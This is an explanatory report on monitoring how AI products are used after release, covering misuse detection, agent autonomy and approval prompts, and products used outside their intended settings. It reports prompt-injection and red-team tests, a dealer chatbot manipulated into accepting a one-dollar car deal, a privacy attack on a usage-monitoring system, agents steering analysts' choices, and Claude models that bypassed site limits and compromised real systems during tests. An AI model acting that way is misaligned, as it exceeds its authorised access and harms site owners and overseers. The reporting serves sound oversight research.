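f = 0.95s + 0.02(1 − s), so s = (f − 0.02) / 0.93

With 29,300 flags in a million messages, *f* is 0.0293 and the formula gives the correct *s* of 1 per cent. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate of false flags. If the detector flagged 2.5 per cent of legitimate messages and the developer assumed 2 per cent, the formula would put the out-of-scope share at about 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Staff can limit this error by regularly checking a random sample of messages, including ones the detector did not flag.

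### Where monitoring does not reach

These methods require the developer to have the messages. Developers often don't have them, especially for products built for a narrow purpose.

OpenAI's Signals data comes from accounts that individuals manage and excludes enterprise customers and Codex. OpenAI expects the data to under-represent business and technical uses. Anthropic's published Clio results also came from consumer accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic also examines some traffic from businesses that use its API, but not from trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. Anthropic says the outside researchers received no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

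The shop's assistant is an API product, so it would not appear in those consumer records. The Economic Index does include some API traffic, in which the shares of automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled between November and February. But these figures combine all customers. A trading firm's agent and a recipe app that had begun to trade stocks would count toward the same category, and nobody could tell from the total that the recipe app was operating outside its intended purpose.

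Even this API data covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic. If the shop uses Claude through another company's cloud, the Index doesn't include its traffic.

Gateways pose a different problem because all their users look like one caller to the developer. A hundred people making ordinary requests can look like one very busy customer with odd habits, and one person misusing the model is hard to pick out among the rest. OpenAI's approval rule for gateways lets it vet the intermediary but not see its users. Clio helped Anthropic trace unusual traffic from several accounts to people who were reselling access to Claude without authorisation, and Anthropic removed them.

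Splitting a task across accounts is harder to detect than repeating the same task across them. Clio groups similar conversations, so it can expose a hundred accounts that all do the same thing, but it would probably put accounts that each do a different part of one job into different groups. The customer who used the shop's assistant to sort her files could also send half of her requests to a rival's model, and then no single company would see the whole task. Ordinary software such as Claude Code also splits work, breaking a programming job into many small requests that Anthropic counts as separate tasks.

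To learn how people use downloaded copies of open-weight models, researchers depend on whoever runs the copies to share records. Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring after release to partly make up for the limits of testing, but developers can't monitor these copies.

Tools such as Clio, which group similar conversations, can miss a single serious misuse because it may never form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, cannot show what people do with an answer, and cannot prove that a kind of use is absent. When a developer reports finding no misuse of some kind, readers need to know how large the sample was, which customers it left out, and how often the detector would have caught a real case.

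### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring would shrink some of these gaps, but it could also intrude on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers. Anthropic says it studies general use only in aggregate, and that its employees have no access to raw conversations for that purpose. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for Signals, in which software removes identifying details from messages before classifiers analyze them.

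Researchers have disputed how much protection this gives. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and fed it artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. They then added conversations written to make the system reveal somebody else's. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target conversations, and was almost never wrong when confident. The model meant to check the results for private information missed major leaks.

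The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system, and fewer conversations were vulnerable when the total number of conversations was large. Anthropic questioned how practical the attack was but accepted the general risk, and was exploring better filters and tighter access. In an outside audit of the research programme, Imperial College London was "unable to reidentify any users".

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations. They say that publishing results and admitting more researchers give such a person a motive and an opportunity. They want formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had considered differential privacy and found it difficult to apply to descriptions in ordinary language.

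The difficulty is smaller for the drift measure, which needs only counts. If a shop randomly raises or lowers each category's count by a few messages, a count of 250 messages about returns hardly changes, and an outsider learns very little about any one customer who sent a message or two. However, the published result would contain no descriptions, so a new and unexpected use would show up only as growth in the "other" category.

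Noise of this kind doesn't help a developer stop a particular user, because the developer has to connect messages to an account. Anthropic therefore removes some of Clio's privacy layers when it looks for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues defend this by saying that only a few staff see the results and that nobody loses an account because of a Clio group alone. Users have no way to check whether Anthropic keeps to these limits.

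The shop could spare its customers some of this by monitoring the assistant itself. It already holds their orders and messages, and it knows better than the developer which uses are in scope. It could send the developer only monthly totals, but the developer would then have to trust the shop's totals, even in months when the assistant had begun doing something the shop didn't want to report.

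## How much autonomy and access users add over time

Records of what people ask an AI system don't show how much it does on its own or what it can access. A shop's customers could ask only about returns all year while the shop lets its agent issue more and more refunds unsupervised. The best evidence on this kind of deployment drift comes from coding agents, because their software can log each time a person approves a step, stops the agent or turns off approvals.

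### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, by default, it could read files but needed a person to approve each edit or command, but that users could turn on auto-approve.

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined how often users turned on full auto-approve. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 or more did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets the rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

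Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been less inclined from the start to check every step.

Anthropic also measured the length of turns, the stretches in which Claude works before it stops. Across all interactive use, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It later dipped to about 42 minutes, according to a figure Ftrain quotes from the study. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

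The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, has a similar pattern, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Most people therefore still use the agent in short bursts. But the rare long runs matter for a safety argument, because a service with a million turns a day would have a thousand above the 99.9th percentile.

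Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. This supports a milder reading, in which people stop approving each step and watch the work instead. But part of the increase may arise because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone on auto-approve has to interrupt. Interrupting also comes too late to prevent what the agent has already done, and it requires somebody to be watching.

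People have kept more control over what the agent is used for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. This is close to the split Drexler expected between strategic and tactical decisions.

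An agent can still influence decisions that users keep for themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. 86 per cent of the time, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been assigned to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But a shop manager who sets the refund policy with an agent's help may have less control over it than she thinks.

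### When the developer changes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic increased Claude Code's default autonomy. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

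People who had pinned a different default kept it, and Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on the three plans.

A programmer who had never opened the settings menu therefore gave the agent more freedom on 14 August than on 13 August, even though their trust in it had not increased. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy should be treated as a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of better models, and this change was clearly such a decision.

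Some loosening of permissions is harder for users to notice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes let an automatic reviewer approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set permissions for the remote browser.

For other users, auto mode is stricter than what they had before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run unprompted, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let any Python program run, and a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside and sends the commands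 to the classifier. But users who had deliberately chosen a looser default received at most an invitation to switch to auto mode.

### Whether the approval prompt was a working limit

Anthropic's case for the change starts from the finding that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a figure of 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue" in people who face too many prompts. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they were evidently willing to say no when asked about the direction of their project.

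The usefulness of approval prompts depends on how many of the dangerous commands people refuse, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the prompts were useless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task in a special environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Auto mode then judged the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

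| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

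The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than a programmer protecting her company's database would. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The programmer would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But these percentages don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, such harm would have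 occurred in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been working on different tasks.

Two outside groups tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

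On this evidence, the prompt limited the agent's actions poorly, at least for a typical user, and the classifier probably limits them better. Anthropic compares auto mode with the average person clicking through prompts, not with a careful reviewer. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The prompt limited running time much more effectively. An agent that has to wait for a click can't work through the night, even if the person clicks carelessly. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave Claude running for hours, and one customer, Nuro, uses it for research agents that work overnight. The new default strengthened the check on single actions for many users but removed the need for a person to be there.

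### OpenClaw and the access that users grant

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, leaves most choices to the user, whereas Claude Code's developer decides which modes to offer. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It appeared in November 2025, and by August 2026 more than 370,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what the agent's users wrote on Reddit between late January and late April 2026. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments that mentioned the agent and used a language model to select first-person accounts. GPT-5 mini then labelled what each writer cared about (such as autonomy, cost or security), which part of the agent this concerned, and whether the writer had got what they wanted. The main analysis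 covers 73,093 posts.

Autonomy was the most common concern, appearing in 19.9 per cent of posts. In the group of posts about autonomy and the user's own wellbeing, writers described their wishes as fulfilled 77.3 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues found that some users in this group steadily gave the agent more access even when nothing had gone wrong. One was arranging a phone number for it and "access to a debit card with access to capital".

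Other users valued limits. Roughly one post in ten was about what the agent could access and who controlled this, and only 44.4 per cent of those posts described the writer's wishes as fulfilled. One person had installed OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files. Another let it work on outgoing messages under the rule that "nothing sends without a human". Users were generally content with limits they had set before a run and with records they could read afterwards. They objected to requests for approval during a run, especially for steps they had already approved.

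The finding about growing access comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, 40 of them about autonomy, so it is less firm than the full collection of 73,093 posts makes it look. One researcher did the initial labelling. The posts do not show what share of users gave the agent more access. The researchers also could not link posts to individuals, so they could not track whether the same person gave more access over time, and one enthusiast may have written dozens of the posts.

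Early adopters who post on Reddit are also unlikely to represent everyone who uses the agent, and using a model to label their posts adds errors. In a trial on 50 posts, the first filter found 78 per cent of the first-person accounts, and 90 per cent of the posts it kept were first-person accounts. In a test on 400 posts, the model's accuracy was at least 90 per cent for the main labels but noticeably worse for rare categories. The test probably overstated the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the categories and the people checking the labels could see the model's answers.

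The study is therefore good evidence that some people extend an agent's access and others restrict it, but poor evidence of how many do either. Ma and colleagues recommend that agents start with narrow access and let users widen it. One user complained that OpenClaw's default configuration instead left its control panel open to anyone who found the computer's network address.

Access can also outlast the job it was granted for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, permissions a user gives for one purpose gradually extend to others. The shop might connect its email so an agent can find one lost complaint, then forget to disconnect it. All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person involved at every step did not rule out any of them.

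### Differences between people

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave an agent in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The researchers then split each rating into an overall average, an effect of the developer, an effect of the activity and a remainder:

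rating = average + developer + activity + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variance in the autonomy ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1 per cent. The other 70.3 per cent includes variation in how individual developers treat particular activities, as well as measurement error. Testing most often received high autonomy, with 53 per cent of respondents giving it a 4 or 5, but 12 per cent kept the agent under close supervision. Limiting a coding agent to one activity would therefore not determine how independently developers let it run.

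About 64 per cent of respondents also told Wu and colleagues that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was nearly as common among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61 per cent) as among those who did not (67 per cent). Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they were asked to approve.

Gwern's argument implies that people will drop their checks first where mistakes do little harm. The survey only partly supports this. Respondents were least likely to approve actions without close review when these involved reading passwords and other sensitive files (21 per cent), and most likely when they involved access to the internet and connected tools (36 per cent). But developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven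 types of action. So did people who knew of security incidents involving agents. Perhaps they rely on watching the agent instead, as 57 per cent of all respondents said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible. Wu and colleagues also surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether anyone had become more relaxed over time.

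### Trust, defaults and changing users

If a product's average autonomy rises, existing users may have come to trust it more, the developer may have changed the default, or different people may have started using it. These causes call for different responses. A developer can reverse a default in a day, but users' trust will probably keep growing as long as the agent works well, and new users may need limits that earlier users did not.

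Some growth in trust may be well founded, since people may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, not because they have become careless. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

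Claude Code's users and their tasks have also changed. Anthropic found that management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software. Between October and April, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions, while writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to 20 per cent. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from users who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices.

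A simple calculation separates the effect of changing users from changes in behaviour. Let *w* be a group's share of all sessions and *a* the share of its own sessions that run on auto-approve. The overall rate is *A* = Σ *wa*, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

ΔA = Σ ā Δw + Σ w̄ Δa

The bars mark averages of the old and new values. Suppose office workers run 80 per cent of sessions in January and programmers run the other 20 per cent. Office workers use auto-approve 10 per cent of the time and programmers 50 per cent, so the overall rate is 18 per cent. By June each group runs half the sessions and programmers use auto-approve 60 per cent of the time, so the overall rate is 35 per cent. Of the 17-point rise, 13.5 points come from the changed mix of users and 3.5 from programmers using auto-approve more often.

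The second part still combines trust with defaults. Different data would isolate each cause:

| Cause | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Growing trust | The same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th, with the model and default unchanged |
| Changed default | New accounts that the developer assigns at random to the old or new default |
| Changed users | Autonomy within fixed groups, such as occupations or sign-up months, alongside each group's share of sessions |

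Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users doesn't meet the first test unless it tracks the same people over time. Someone who joined in September would have had newer models by January as well as more experience. Comparing January's newcomers with September's would help separate the two effects, because a rise in autonomy or access among people in their first few sessions can't come from their own experience with the product.

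The August change offers a rough version of the second test. The default changed for Individual and Team plans on 14 August, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so a sudden gap between the two groups would suggest that the default caused it. The comparison would be imperfect because companies use the product differently and their administrators could switch early. Since the change, the share of sessions in auto mode has been a poor measure of trust, unless Anthropic separates people who chose the mode from people who never changed the setting.

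Anthropic has many of the records it would need for these comparisons. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so researchers would have to collect the records from the users. Ma and colleagues propose interviews or diaries that follow the same person across runs.

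## Cases of products used outside their intended setting

A report of a single failure can show that a kind of failure is possible. If a car dealer's chatbot once wrote computer code for a visitor, then such chatbots can be used for tasks outside their scope. The report may also show which limit was missing and who could add it, which usage statistics rarely do.

A case report cannot show how common a failure is. Ten published failures could come from 20 products or from 20,000. Journalists seldom write about an assistant that declined an out-of-scope request. They also prefer failures that are funny or frightening, so a chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice about warranties for a year may never be reported.

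### A car dealer's chatbot

In December 2023, a software engineer browsing cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. Gizmodo reported that he got the chatbot to write a Python script and posted the screenshots, which spread on social media and attracted imitators. According to the AI Incident Database's entry *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, which draws on six reports, one visitor manipulated the chatbot into agreeing with any statement. It then accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called the deal legally binding.

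The chatbot came from Fullpath, a company that adapts ChatGPT for car dealers and links it to their systems. When The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the reports began, they refused questions unrelated to cars, even when the questions were vaguely tied to cars. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a similar failed attempt on other dealers' chatbots. The Autopian had not seen the odd answers first-hand and could not prove that the screenshots were genuine.

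If they were, the chatbot failed to keep to its topic but did little damage, because writing that it accepted a dollar for the car did not complete a sale. It could have done more damage with a tool for signing sales contracts.

The repair was also quick because Fullpath ran the software for many dealers and could tighten all their chatbots at once. A dealer running its own copy of an open-weight model would have had to fix it alone. However, Fullpath acted after strangers had made the problem public, and the chatbots' refusal to answer reporters' questions over one day is weak evidence that the new limits lasted.

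### A teddy bear built on a general model

Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, used an OpenAI model in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and three other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. According to Combs (2025), Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in depth in conversations longer than ten minutes. Walker, in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, reported that it also mentioned a fetish app to the testers.

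The testers were adults who steered some of these conversations, so the results don't show what a typical child would have heard. But a child can easily talk to a toy for ten minutes, and in the chatbot tests described earlier, some models also refused less often as a conversation went on.

Kumma, a toy with a microphone and a speaker, could do even less than the dealer's chatbot. It could not light a match or buy anything, but that did not make it safe, because a child might act on what it said. Limiting a system's tools works well when the system itself would cause the harm, but a toy that gives instructions needs limits on what it says.

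OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer who uses its API, and that it monitors and enforces them. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) also reports that OpenAI acted after PIRG's findings. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore either missed the conversations or not led the company to act on them before the outside test.

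FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, carried out a safety audit and modified the toy. It was on sale again by December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the new version no longer gave instructions about matches or produced sexual content when PIRG tested it. OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension, so it is hard to tell how much each company contributed to the improvement. PIRG also found that toy companies make their products more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, though their safeguards vary in effectiveness.

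*AI Toys* (2026), by the family media reviewer Common Sense Media, reports a January test of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The organisation rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It did not test Kumma, so the rating doesn't show whether FoloToy's repair lasted.

One of its main complaints was that all three toys had features designed to create emotional attachment. This problem differs from Kumma's because a companion toy that makes a child attached to it is working as its maker intended. If that intended use is itself harmful, restricting the toy to it would not make the toy safe.

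### Autopilot and the roads it was designed for

Use outside the intended setting is much better documented for driver assistance than for chatbots, because cars log data, crashes leave physical evidence, and US authorities can demand both. A driver-assistance feature's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for, might be highways with no cross traffic, clear lane markings and a dry surface. A carmaker can describe these conditions in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to respect them. It can also program the car so that the feature won't engage outside them.

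Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech* explains that Tesla defined an operational design domain for Autopilot but did not stop drivers from using it outside that domain.

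In May 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash in Florida, on a divided road with occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but its software let them drive there at up to 90 mph with automated steering, BloombergNEF reported. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash. "System safeguards were lacking," its chairman said, according to Fortune (2017). Tesla responded that Autopilot significantly increases safety.

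The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that would restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, according to Traffic Technology Today. Tesla told the board's investigators that this restriction did not suit a Level 2 system, because the driver is responsible for judging where to use it. AP's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reported that the NTSB's new chair wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 that Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations. Meanwhile, Tesla had begun letting customers test software it called "Full Self-Driving" on public roads. The board has no regulatory authority and could only recommend changes, AP noted.

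Tesla's position would be reasonable if drivers supervised the system well in practice. A driver can see a junction or a patch of ice that the designers never listed, and a fixed list of roads might exclude some where an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely.

### What the regulator found in 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can open investigations into defects. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises its review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the data were insufficient. The other 467 fell into three groups:

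| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | 31% |
| The driver turned off automatic steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 24% |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA attributed the pattern to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak controls on how drivers used it and how much of the driving it took over. The agency concluded that the resulting misuse was foreseeable.

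The 145 crashes on slippery roads are the clearest cases of use outside the recommended conditions, because Tesla advised against using Autopilot on such roads. NHTSA did not sort the frontal crashes by type of road, so its totals can't show how many deaths a road restriction would have prevented. At least one of the frontal crashes resembled the Florida case. In July 2023, a Tesla in Virginia hit a lorry turning across a rural highway with cross traffic. The board had asked Tesla six years earlier to restrict Autopilot on that kind of road.

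Most of the frontal crashes seem to involve a different limit, the requirement that a person supervise the system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. In 59 of these, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, for ten seconds or more. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

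These drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's attention check. The NTSB has long criticised carmakers for inferring attention from pressure on the steering wheel, because a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is looking at the road. Clicking to approve an AI agent's action likewise doesn't show that the user has reviewed it.

NHTSA's sample does not include drivers who watched the road and avoided a crash. The findings therefore show that supervision failed in hundreds of crashes, but they do not show what share of Autopilot users were inattentive.

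The crash rate is also unknown. Tesla's cars automatically report mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. If Autopilot crashes follow the same pattern, the automatic reports miss about four out of five. For this reason, NHTSA reviewed the circumstances of each crash instead of simply comparing Tesla's count with other carmakers' counts.

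NHTSA also test-drove cars comparable to Tesla's. When a driver tried to correct Autopilot's steering, the Tesla resisted and then switched automatic steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier and said the name "Autopilot" could also lead drivers to trust the system too much.

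### Whether the recall worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and promised better warnings and controls on engaging the system. By the end of 2025, it had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the remedy, with no recorded injuries, and mentions concerns from preliminary tests of remedied cars. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A car might therefore count as remedied even if its owner never turned that part on.

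A rough comparison makes the recall look successful. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the three groups in the last year of its original review, or about 18 a month. The 20 later crashes happened within four and a half months of the recall, or four to five a month.

But NHTSA had only begun its follow-up when it counted those 20, and many cars had the remedy for only part of the period. Neither figure is adjusted for how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, so it is still unclear whether the remedy made drivers more attentive.

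In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a separate analysis of whether Full Self-Driving can detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver in time. The agency's file lists one fatality. Visibility is harder to use as a limit than road type, because a car can use a map to detect that it has left a motorway, while fog or glare may impair the cameras it needs to recognise the problem.

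### Hands-free driving on mapped roads

Ford took a different approach with BlueCruise, another Level 2 system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes its two modes in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

| | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | No restriction by road type | Only approved highways that Ford calls Blue Zones |
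| Checks on the driver | Steering wheel pressure and direction of gaze | Direction of gaze |
| Maximum speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

Blue Zones are highways that have been mapped in detail and have dedicated entrance and exit ramps, so vehicles don't normally cross traffic. The software allows hands-free driving only in these zones, and a driver can't override this by ignoring the manual. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

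Ford made the car's autonomy depend on its surroundings, much as Safin and Balta recommend for AI agents. It restricted hands-free driving to the Blue Zones, but drivers can still use automated steering on many roads outside them if they keep their hands on the wheel.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes, killing three people. Both were on highways where Ford allowed that mode. One struck a stopped Honda in San Antonio at almost 75 mph. The other, in Philadelphia, was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

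The map restriction worked in both crashes, in that the cars were on approved roads, but those roads included situations that the car could not handle. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it worried that false alarms would make cars brake for signs or bridges. Yet hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stopped vehicle reliably at high speed in the dark.

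Hands-free mode also stayed on through roadworks unless they closed or narrowed a lane. Ford's speed-limit feature could be off, and when it was on, drivers could set it as much as 20 mph above the posted limit. Each of these choices meant that the approved setting included conditions in which not all of the system worked.

The check on drivers' attention also had gaps. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in glances of no more than 0.4 seconds, and each glance reset the timer for the next warning. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. When investigators recreated her position, the camera classified a person looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as looking through the windscreen.

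The NTSB considered Ford's combination of steering and gaze checks better than steering checks alone, but it still asked Ford to make new cars detect repeated short distractions and to require working emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on (NTSB, 2026). It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. The two crashes show that keeping a system on approved roads is not enough if approval doesn't account for speed, roadworks and the driver, though they don't show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

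### Robotaxis in a service area

A robotaxi has no driver to supervise it, so its operator has to decide where it can go. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. These have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot drive one down an unsuitable road. Tesla's earlier warnings to Autopilot owners did not prevent them from using the system on unsuitable roads.

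Tesla can still widen the setting in which the cars operate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the company plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. NHTSA is also auditing how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. Tesla may have judged some of those standards inapplicable to a car without manual controls.

Some conditions inside a fixed service area also change by the hour. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drove too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to investigate, so the claim is still an allegation. If it is correct, the cars broke a speed limit inside the area Tesla chose for them.

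### Settings that a developer runs itself

All these products had outside users, but a setting can also turn out wider than intended when only the developer uses the system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, a model sent a police department a message offering information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

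Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The models had worked around some restrictions while online, so Anthropic removed the access instead of relying on further restrictions.

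A misunderstanding between two organisations can also leave a setting open. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find such cases, which is possible only if the runs are recorded.

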